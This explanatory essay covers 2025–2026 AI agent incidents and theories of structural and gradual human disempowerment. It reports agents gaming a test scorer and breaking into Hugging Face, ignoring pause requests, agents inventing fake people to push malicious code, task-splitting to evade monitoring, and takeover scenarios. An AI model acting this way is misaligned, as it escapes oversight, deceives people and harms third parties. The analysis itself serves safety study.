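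Better models do not always help. Anthropic says that its Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. A more capable agent can do more damage before such a truce. Anthropic also says that skill at carrying out a task does not make a model better at getting along with others. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that sophisticated agents competing for a shared resource did better than simple ones when the resource was plentiful, but worse when it was scarce.

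In some cases there may be no faulty model to correct. Bakker changed how far cheating spread without changing the model. The pricing agents were maximising profit as instructed, and a model better at following that instruction could well keep prices higher. In the cable crisis, a system that expects its rival to act would get a payoff of 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so making only that system more cautious would leave its country worse off. Both countries would gain if each system could verify that the other would wait.

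## Were the AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 failures of a model or of a system?

In an experiment, researchers can change the model and keep the rest of the group the same, or the reverse. A real incident happens only once, so finding its cause means asking whether a better model, a different arrangement or a different human decision would have prevented it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company found no tampering with the public models on its site and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

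The agents were taking an internal test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Each was supposed to work alone, on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

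| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using such notes, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI's repairs happen to erase their messages |
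| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

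Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden strings by cheating, but they expected OpenAI's automatic scorer to check their method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check the method, so they could have passed with the strings they already had.

### A model that rarely gave up

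One agent admitted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". An agent working alone could have cited the impossible task, but not the behavior of its peers.

OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and later found that training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of probing became more common as training went on. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

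The agents' deference to one another probably came from training too. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and believes that the habit carried over to settings without one. One agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and resumed.

The return of the message board is good evidence for blaming the model. OpenAI had erased the old messages, yet about a day after the tests resumed, agents were exchanging new ones. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had already begun doing the same elsewhere on the server. Erasing the messages had not removed the tendencies the model learned in training. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described the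 incident as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks, though the company had first treated it mainly as a security problem.

The research model's 95 per cent share is weaker evidence, because it could mean either that this model was much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol or that OpenAI had run many more copies of it.

### What the board added

At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. An agent arriving at that point found working tools, a list of jobs and hundreds of other agents already at work.

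The board also let agents do things that none could have done alone. Scoring began only after an agent had finished, so no agent could watch its own answer being scored and use what it learned. Through the board, some agents arranged to finish early so that others could find out what the scorer did, and several gave up their own chance of passing to do this. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed several of the group's milestones. This supports the capability claim, although nobody ran the comparison.

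It is harder to say how much the group worsened its members' behaviour. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90 per cent figure describes agents that were probably more willing than most. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group. Most therefore had a reason of their own to join, though they might never have thought of attacking Hugging Face without the board.

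These counts are rough. The researchers had little time to check them and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents behaved as a tribe rather than a swarm, because they developed shared norms, made sacrifices for the group and set up institutions that could outlast any member. They had commands for pausing work and a way to prove who had written a message. One agent whose budget was running out passed its notes to a successor, which then directed hundreds of others. By List's conditions, the agents together look much more like a group agent than the naming-game populations did. But their main aim as a group was to get impossible tasks past the scorer, which most of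 them already wanted individually. OpenAI also found agents overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

Morris says the agents went through the same steps as human cultural evolution, only faster. A simpler explanation is that they had learned from human writing how organisations work.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual filters off to measure the most the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stressed that models are especially capable of such operations when developers remove these safeguards. There was a reason to remove the filters, which would have flagged the agents' ordinary work on the test as dangerous.

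That reason does not apply to monitoring. OpenAI already used programs that read agents' reasoning and alert staff to signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the monitors it had in early July might have done less well.

An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. In the purchasing office, the ledger contained every price, but nobody knew about the 60 per cent increase. Similarly, one team at OpenAI had seen the messages in late May, and the staff who handled the 27 June alert had connected the activity to an improvised message board. But the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know about the board or understand its importance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent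 root cause investigations* put the delay before OpenAI recognised its own models' role at a week or more, but it was about eight weeks counting from the first sighting in May.

No agent alerted a person either, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that even considered it. Some thought it was not their job, while others saw no way to do it. Some agents did refuse to join, and a few objected on the board or tried to stop the transfer of private data. But each refusal removed only one of hundreds of attackers, and a report might have stopped them all. Reporting would have required both a model inclined to do it and somewhere to send the report.

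### Would anything have stopped it?

A model that stopped when it met an impossible task would have had little reason to look for the board. OpenAI is now training its models to stop in such cases and to distrust instructions from agents without authority over them. But with tens of thousands of agents running, a rare lapse would still happen somewhere, and the board let one agent's discovery reach all the others.

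Changing the setup around the same model could also have made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and control program that its customers get. In some preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is the strongest evidence from the incident for the system-level view, because the models themselves had not changed. Even so, the instructions worked only because the models were disposed to follow them. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained.

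The simplest remedy would have been for people at OpenAI to stop the run on 27 June and restart it only after dealing with the message board. This attack would then probably not have happened, even with the same model. But the model would have kept its tendencies and might have acted on them in some later test.

Withdrawing that model after its agents had been at work would also not have been enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain control of the server. A safety test of either model alone would not have revealed this path.

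The evidence about causes comes mostly from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of the early warnings.

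### Fake identities in a government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

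Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 per cent. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs. Since all the models faced the same exercise, this suggests that the choice of model mattered. But the nine runs were not independent, because one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity.

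AISI's own choices contributed. It gave the agents open access to the internet, switched off the developers' filters and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. These factors can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

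Limiting the agents to the websites they needed for their tools would probably have prevented the contact with strangers, whichever model was running. AISI says it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. A careful person outside the institute stopped the malicious code, and an analysis of the test environment alone would have left that person out.

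AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought they were part of the exercise, its main fault was misreading its situation, which a clearer set-up might have corrected. If it knew they were real, its willingness to deceive them is more worrying and could appear in other settings. When AISI published its findings, it was still agreeing the scope of an independent review with METR.

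### Spies who divided the work

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign from the individual tasks.

In this case, unlike in the two tests, people directed the agents towards a harmful goal. The case resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, in which a model writes an email without access to the context that makes it dangerous. A better model might have refused to divide the campaign into tasks, but the hackers could then have divided it themselves. Better judgment would have helped the remaining agents only if their tasks contained some clue to the campaign's purpose.

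Monitoring that connected the tasks would have had a better chance. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that checking each agent's record separately fails when someone has split a harmful job among several agents. Anthropic could instead block every request in the most dangerous fields, as it has since tried to do with a later model, but this can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, commercial models refused to process the records, so it had to run an open model on its own computers. Attackers can do the same, so better monitoring at Anthropic might have kept Claude out of the espionage campaign without ending it.

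## Could people lose control without any single AI taking it?

OpenAI's staff could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping one test run. Some researchers worry about harms that no single company, government or AI agent could prevent by stopping what it was doing, because the others would carry on with much the same result. In these researchers' threat models, the unit of analysis is a whole society.

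Control here means people's ability to decide where their civilisation is heading. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence over that direction and have no realistic way to win it back. Dependence alone does not meet this standard, since a city that depends on its water company can still replace the managers.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

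Analysts have usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and conditions under which people make decisions.

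According to one account, the railways were to blame for the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure even on countries that wanted only to defend themselves. Historians still debate this account, but it illustrates well how people could lose control even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

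AI could put similar pressure on countries with nuclear weapons. A country with well-hidden missile submarines can wait in a crisis, because it could still retaliate after an attack. If AI made the submarines easier to find, the country might feel that it had to strike first, so AI could contribute to a war even if nobody used an AI weapon.

One test for a structural risk is whether the danger would fall much if a single person or organisation behaved differently. If it would not, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend treating it like an avalanche and asking why the slope became so steep rather than what set it off.

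The categories overlap, however. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had disabled the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. The pressure on the engineers was structural, but the crash was also an accident, and leaving the emergency brake enabled might have prevented it. *clarifications about structural risk from ai* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The term "structural risk" may be more useful as a reminder to look further back for causes.

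### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano told a two-part story about how AI could go wrong. The first part unfolds slowly. A program that learns by trial and error does well at goals people can measure quickly, because it can try many strategies and keep the ones that score best. But the measure often differs from what people want. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. The police could halve the number of reports by preventing 500 burglaries, or by making complaints so tedious that only a quarter of victims report them. As AI gets better at improving such figures, it will also find more ways to improve them without preventing any crime.

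Christiano expects people to notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But eventually the system becomes too complex for them to correct without AI, and that AI needs a measurable target too. People really do get richer for a while, so well-informed observers can disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

The second part ends suddenly, and it depends on the goals of AI systems. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an influence-seeking model would have a reason to score well because people give more responsibility to models that do. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such models, but he found it very plausible that it would by default. They would behave well as long as people could correct them. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems would fail and set off failures in others. The influence-seeking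 models would now have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from cooperating.

The slow failure could happen even if every model did exactly what its owner asked, so searching models for hidden aims would not reveal it. The sudden failure requires hidden aims, although Christiano says they could also arise in a whole economy of interacting agents. Slow failure makes sudden failure harder to survive, because people who have handed over most of the work cannot easily take it back. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this handover to delegating work to 100 billion employees: "you've made some collective system much more powerful than humans".

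### Firms that trade with one another

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a different slow failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls it the production web, and it develops as follows:

1. Technology companies sell AI assistants that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
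2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so others automate too.
3. Highly automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, because they can agree deals faster. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside their web.
4. One of them develops an assistant that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, with generous payments.
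5. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need to understand the trades.
6. People receive plentiful cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that they are, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.
7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

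Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand more reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one person wanders off, and it matters little who is in front. Similarly, in the production web, competitive pressure keeps automation going whichever companies lead it.

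The early steps seem more plausible than the later ones. An automated firm could take part in all these trades and still do what its shareholders wanted. Competition would then have removed the managers but left the owners in control. Critch assumes that the firms' real objectives are opaque and come from how their software learned to be productive. His story therefore relies on badly aligned models as well as competition.

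Competition could also work against owners who want to spend their profits. Suppose two equally large firms each earn 10 per cent a year on their assets, and one pays half of this to its shareholders while the other reinvests everything. The first grows by 5 per cent a year and the second by 10, so after 50 years the second is about ten times as large. But somebody, or some AI, would have to prefer growth to spending throughout, and shareholders with working voting rights could demand their money.

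### What institutions need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if firms never turn against them. Institutions serve people partly because voters, consumers and strikers deliberately steer them, and partly because they need people to do their work. If AI can do that work, the second reason disappears, and people's deliberate choices lose much of their influence.

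Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and wages have made up about 60 per cent for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their labour. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that a fully automated economy should provide what people want, as shown by what they buy. Such an economy would serve people only in proportion to their spending, so those without wages would need another source of income.

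Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. If AI systems write, select and pass on ideas, an idea could spread even if its human followers fare badly. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce the same behaviour even in other companies' models.

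Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Those that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens can more easily ignore them. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated security forces would have less reason to worry about ordinary taxpayers or soldiers.

A healthy government could try to correct a failing economy by, for example, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies could also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the state regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they hear. Trouble in the economy, culture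 or government can therefore weaken the other two.

People could become richer throughout this process. Suppose the human economy grows by 2 per cent a year, while a machine economy starts at a hundredth of its size and grows by 30 per cent a year. The two are the same size after 19 years. After 30 years, the human economy has grown by 81 per cent but makes up 6.5 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy.

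*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which inequality among people rises at first but may fall again as the AI economy becomes more self-contained and the human share of the total economy shrinks towards nothing. Someone tracking only inequality statistics could easily miss the decline in the human share.

### Many small harms, then a collapse

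*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also argues that a catastrophe need not begin with one dramatic event. It contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, this happens abruptly, for instance when a superintelligence pursues a destructive goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse. Greenhouse gases build up in a similar way, since each emission does little by itself.

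Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage.

Kasirzadeh describes a society that becomes fragile and then breaks, and blackouts, fraud and public mistrust would be warning signs. Those signs could be absent from the gradual loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions may work more smoothly than ever and there might be fast growth and low crime.

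### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out conflict and organised resistance, although people have often fought over new technology. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a panic that makes it fail, and expecting very powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

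Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that a country that gives up the benefits of AI will fall behind those that do not, so successful resistance would need international coordination. Jedlička is surely right that history will be less smooth than they describe, but conflict would not necessarily leave people in control. It might lead frightened governments to automate their armies sooner.

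A more optimistic objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people and help them respond. It could explain complicated laws to citizens, point out that a company was losing the ability to overrule its software, or negotiate agreements between rivals. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree and recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, because institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI follows its instructions. A manager who hears the warning may still automate because her competitors will. The objection is therefore stronger against scenarios in which nobody notices the danger than against those in which everyone notices but competition deters anyone from stopping first.

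*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a form of AI-run company with human owners, says that people will also keep their legal powers to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting may continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them what to enact, how to write it and what existing law means. On ownership, they cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. That example shows that ownership may not preserve power, but the aristocrats lost theirs to other people, who still needed human workers.

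Norway is a partial counterexample to the comparison with oil states. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that it is a democracy that invests its oil revenue in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work. Its case suggests that good institutions can survive a large income from elsewhere, but we can't infer from it whether they would survive if the state needed nothing from its people. The quality of institutions at the start probably matters, as *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues. The gradual disempowerment thesis assumes that institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes, and misjudging how well they do so would affect the rest of the argument.

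### Looking for a rate

The most serious gap in the argument is that nobody has measured how fast people are losing influence, if they are. Figures on AI use do not measure this. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost power, and many would say they have gained some.

A fall in labour's share of national income is also an ambiguous sign, because total wages can rise at the same time. If AI raises output from 100 to 130 while the workers' share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, total wages rise from 60 to 65. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that the share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, so a technology that lowered it could raise wages. This doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose own illustration has wages growing at first and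 then collapsing before automation is complete.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tests whether customers would keep people in production even if AI could replace them. Participants designed computer games with an AI coding agent, and others bought them. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, games that an AI designed alone did better than those of human producers, including professional creatives, which the producers did not expect. Buyers were not willing to pay more when told that a person had designed a game. At least for games, this removes one reason to be confident that people will stay in production. Customers may care more about having a person teach their children or hear their confession.

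*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the competitive pressure itself. Each of N identical firms chooses the share α of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s in labour costs, but the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises with the square of α, at a rate set by k. Laid-off workers spend less, which costs the whole sector ℓ in sales per automated task. The firms split sales equally, so each bears only 1/N of the loss it causes. It follows that each firm's most profitable choice is

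α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

while the firms would earn the most together at

α = (s − ℓ) / k

Suppose there are ten firms, s is $40, ℓ is $30 and k is $100. Each firm automates 37 per cent of its tasks, although 10 per cent would be best for all of them, and their profits are lower than if none had automated. Every firm has acted sensibly and no AI has misbehaved, so this is a clear example of structural risk. But both owners and workers lose money, which gives the owners a reason to support a tax or a common limit. Owners in the production web would have no such reason, because their firms could sell to one another instead of to people.

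People's ability to regain influence depends partly on whether they could still do the work. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people's capacity to adapt, which suffers when AI assistance replaces their own exploration. Below a critical level of assistance, people can keep this capacity only if they start with enough of it. Above that level, everyone's capacity eventually falls to zero. The critical level comes from the model's assumed equation, so it is a reason to look for such collapses rather than an estimate of when one would occur.

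Checking AI's work takes skill. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy" with rapid growth and little human control, in which too few people check what machines produce and AI checkers have the same blind spots as the AI they check. The paper's model also includes forces that could prevent this, such as AI-made practice exercises, which could replace some of the experience people used to gain in junior jobs.

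*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that people could begin to lose control before AI agents work alone. Workers will probably first compete against teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their output fits human values poorly, important work could move away from those values while people are still nominally doing it.

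### Is the system intelligent, or only drifting?

Critch advises against treating the production web as an agent. He attributes its persistence to a control loop in which competition rewards companies that produce faster and eliminates the rest, so if someone blocks one path to automation, companies find another. A group agent would also be expected to find ways around obstacles, but nothing in the web has to represent the aim of excluding people, because selection among companies can produce the same result. The web might still be highly capable in Legg and Hutter's sense, since it could make almost anything.

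People who had lost their farmland and drinking water would be no better off for knowing that nothing had intended the loss. The distinction matters much more to a government predicting the effects of a tax on AI. If people are losing influence only because AI is cheap, a tax in one country should slow that loss there. If competition between countries is driving it, much of the automated work may move abroad, and the tax would have to apply in many countries to have much effect. If the companies' AI systems can plan ahead together, they may start lobbying against the tax before anyone proposes it.

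## Does looking at the whole system understate the danger of one capable model?

In the production web, competition pushes people out whichever companies lead it, so an analyst could explain the danger without examining any particular model. Critics of the system-level view think this approach could fail badly if one model became far more capable than the rest. An analyst studying markets and rules might then list that model as one component among many, even though it was the source of almost all the danger.

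Critics can give four reasons why looking at the whole system understates the danger of one capable model. Nearly all of a network's ability may come from its strongest model. Millions of AI agents may be copies of one model, and so share one set of values. A capable model could use banks, courts and companies for its own ends. And while researchers study the system, laboratories can keep training stronger models without any limit.

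### Dividing the credit in the purchasing office

Suppose the purchasing office faces 100 difficult orders. The table gives invented figures for how many it would handle with a weak or a strong model, with and without written procedures.

| | No procedures | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 | 10 |
| Strong model | 60 | 80 |

If the office upgrades its model first, the upgrade adds 60 orders and the procedures then add 20. If it introduces the procedures first, they add 10 and the upgrade then adds 70. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains from cooperation, averages each factor's contribution over both orders:

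- model: (60 + 70) / 2 = 65
- procedures: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15

The model gets about four fifths of the credit, as the critics would expect, but that share depends on the baseline. Suppose the alternative to the strong model is last year's model, which handles 50 orders without the procedures and 72 with them. Upgrading to the strong model then adds 10 orders without the procedures and 8 with them, an average of 9. The procedures add 22 orders with the old model and 20 with the strong one, an average of 21. The model now gets credit for only 9 of the 30 additional orders, although the office still handles 80 orders in exactly the same way.

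The baseline for the procedures matters too. If "no procedures" also means no access to the payment system, neither model can complete an order without them. Compared with the original weak model, the strong one then adds nothing without the procedures and 70 with them, so its average share is 35, and the procedures get 45. Two people who disagree about whether the ability lies in the model or the office may be making different comparisons.

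They may also be using different formulas. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests AI on medical tasks, divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness (another word for the scaffold), the interaction between them and chance differences between runs. It counts the interaction as part of the harness's share. This method gives the procedures less than 6 per cent of the variation in the table's four figures, compared with 19 per cent of the Shapley credit. The method squares each difference, which increases the larger factor's share.

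Scaffolds matter more in tests of coding agents than procedures do in the invented office. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the leaderboard of SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair 500 real software faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired between 168 and 317 of them, depending on which of nine scaffolds it had. The paper then models each score as the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect. By this estimate, the best and worst models differ by 47.9 percentage points and the best and worst scaffolds by 37.6. The fit is almost perfect, but a close fit was likely with 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores. The comparison also depends on which agents were entered, since scaffolds would look more important on a leaderboard limited to one year's models than on one covering a decade.

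Scaffolds still matter for more recent models. On a harder version of the test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's own coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). That difference of 9.5 points is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful progress in models.

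Adding scaffolding can make a system perform worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculates Shapley values for five parts of a scaffold by testing a small model with all 32 combinations of them. On questions that require several facts, tools raised the score by about 18 points on average, while a planning step lowered it by 3. On school mathematics problems, the full scaffold scored 24 per cent, but a version without planning or memory scored 43 per cent. These Shapley values don't measure the model's contribution, because the model was present in every combination. They can help someone choose a scaffold, but they can't show whether the model or the scaffold matters more.

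Studies of teams also support the critics. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of different models scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent below their best member on difficult tests, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and the problem grew with the size of the team. This tendency to compromise also limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the work. Testing the best member alone would therefore have shown more ability than testing the team. But in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), eight agents running on a mixture of models beat eight running on the best single model by 14 points on a test of formal logic. Assessors therefore can't safely treat the strongest member's score as an upper limit for the group.

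Dividing the credit may be the wrong calculation for assessing danger. If the worry is that the drafting model will slip out of the office's control, the relevant figure is the 60 orders it can handle without procedures. If the worry is that thieves will take over the whole office, the relevant figure is the 80 orders the office can handle. If the aim is to reduce the office's ability quickly, the strong model is the better part to remove, because removing it cuts 70 orders and removing the procedures cuts 20. On these figures the critics are right to start with the strong model, but they would need similar figures for a real system, and few exist.

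### Ten minds in a million copies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, imagines a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that "basically 10 minds" would then decide almost everything. He added that nobody can choose those minds' values, because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the aims its developers intend.

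This is more worrying than a correlated failure, because copies that shared an aim could deliberately cover for one another. Tomašev and colleagues mention this similarity as an advantage, since the aims of agents built on one model may conflict less. But that helps people only if the shared aims are good.

The point also bears on Evans and colleagues' proposal that large populations of AI agents will need institutions more than they need individually virtuous members. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, but it would not work if one person filled all three. Evans and colleagues do ask for AI systems with distinct values, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring program. But if both ran on the same model, the audit would be independent only if different instructions or further training could make the copies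 disagree when it mattered, and someone would have to study the model to find that out.

Copies of a model do not always act together. When Anthropic gave three copies incompatible tasks, they disabled one another's accounts. They may still have had the same values, since copies whose main goal is to finish their own tasks can become rivals when those tasks conflict. Copies have a reason to cooperate if they share a goal for how the world should be, so Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger for models with goals beyond their assigned tasks.

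Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes between a single dominant AI, a small number of AIs in rough balance, and almost countless independent AIs. He thinks several AIs are more likely than one because improvements in intelligence probably bring diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are close together. Rivals should therefore catch up before anyone gets too far ahead. Weaker AIs could also form coalitions against a leader. But he warns that competition among AIs could erode any good values they started with. His middle case is close to Kokotajlo's ten minds, and would look like his third case to anyone who counted agents instead of models.

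### When the system is the instrument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known case for worrying about one very capable AI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). The book tells a story about a single AI called Sable.

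Yudkowsky and Soares defend that choice on the book's website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*. They compare two nuclear reactions, one in which each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average and another in which it produces 1.02. If both start with 1,000 neutrons, the first has about 130 after a hundred rounds and the second about 7,200. Two AI models could likewise be close in ability but have very different effects, if a threshold lay between them. They suspect that such a threshold exists, because chimpanzee brains resemble human brains but only humans built a technological civilisation.

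That human example is awkward for them, since much of what people built came from language and accumulated culture. They call the threshold their best guess and say their argument does not require it. They also say it doesn't really matter whether one AI or a collection carries out a plan to take power from people. It may matter for prevention, however, because a collection has to coordinate through messages that monitors can intercept, while much of a single model's plan can stay inside the model until it acts.

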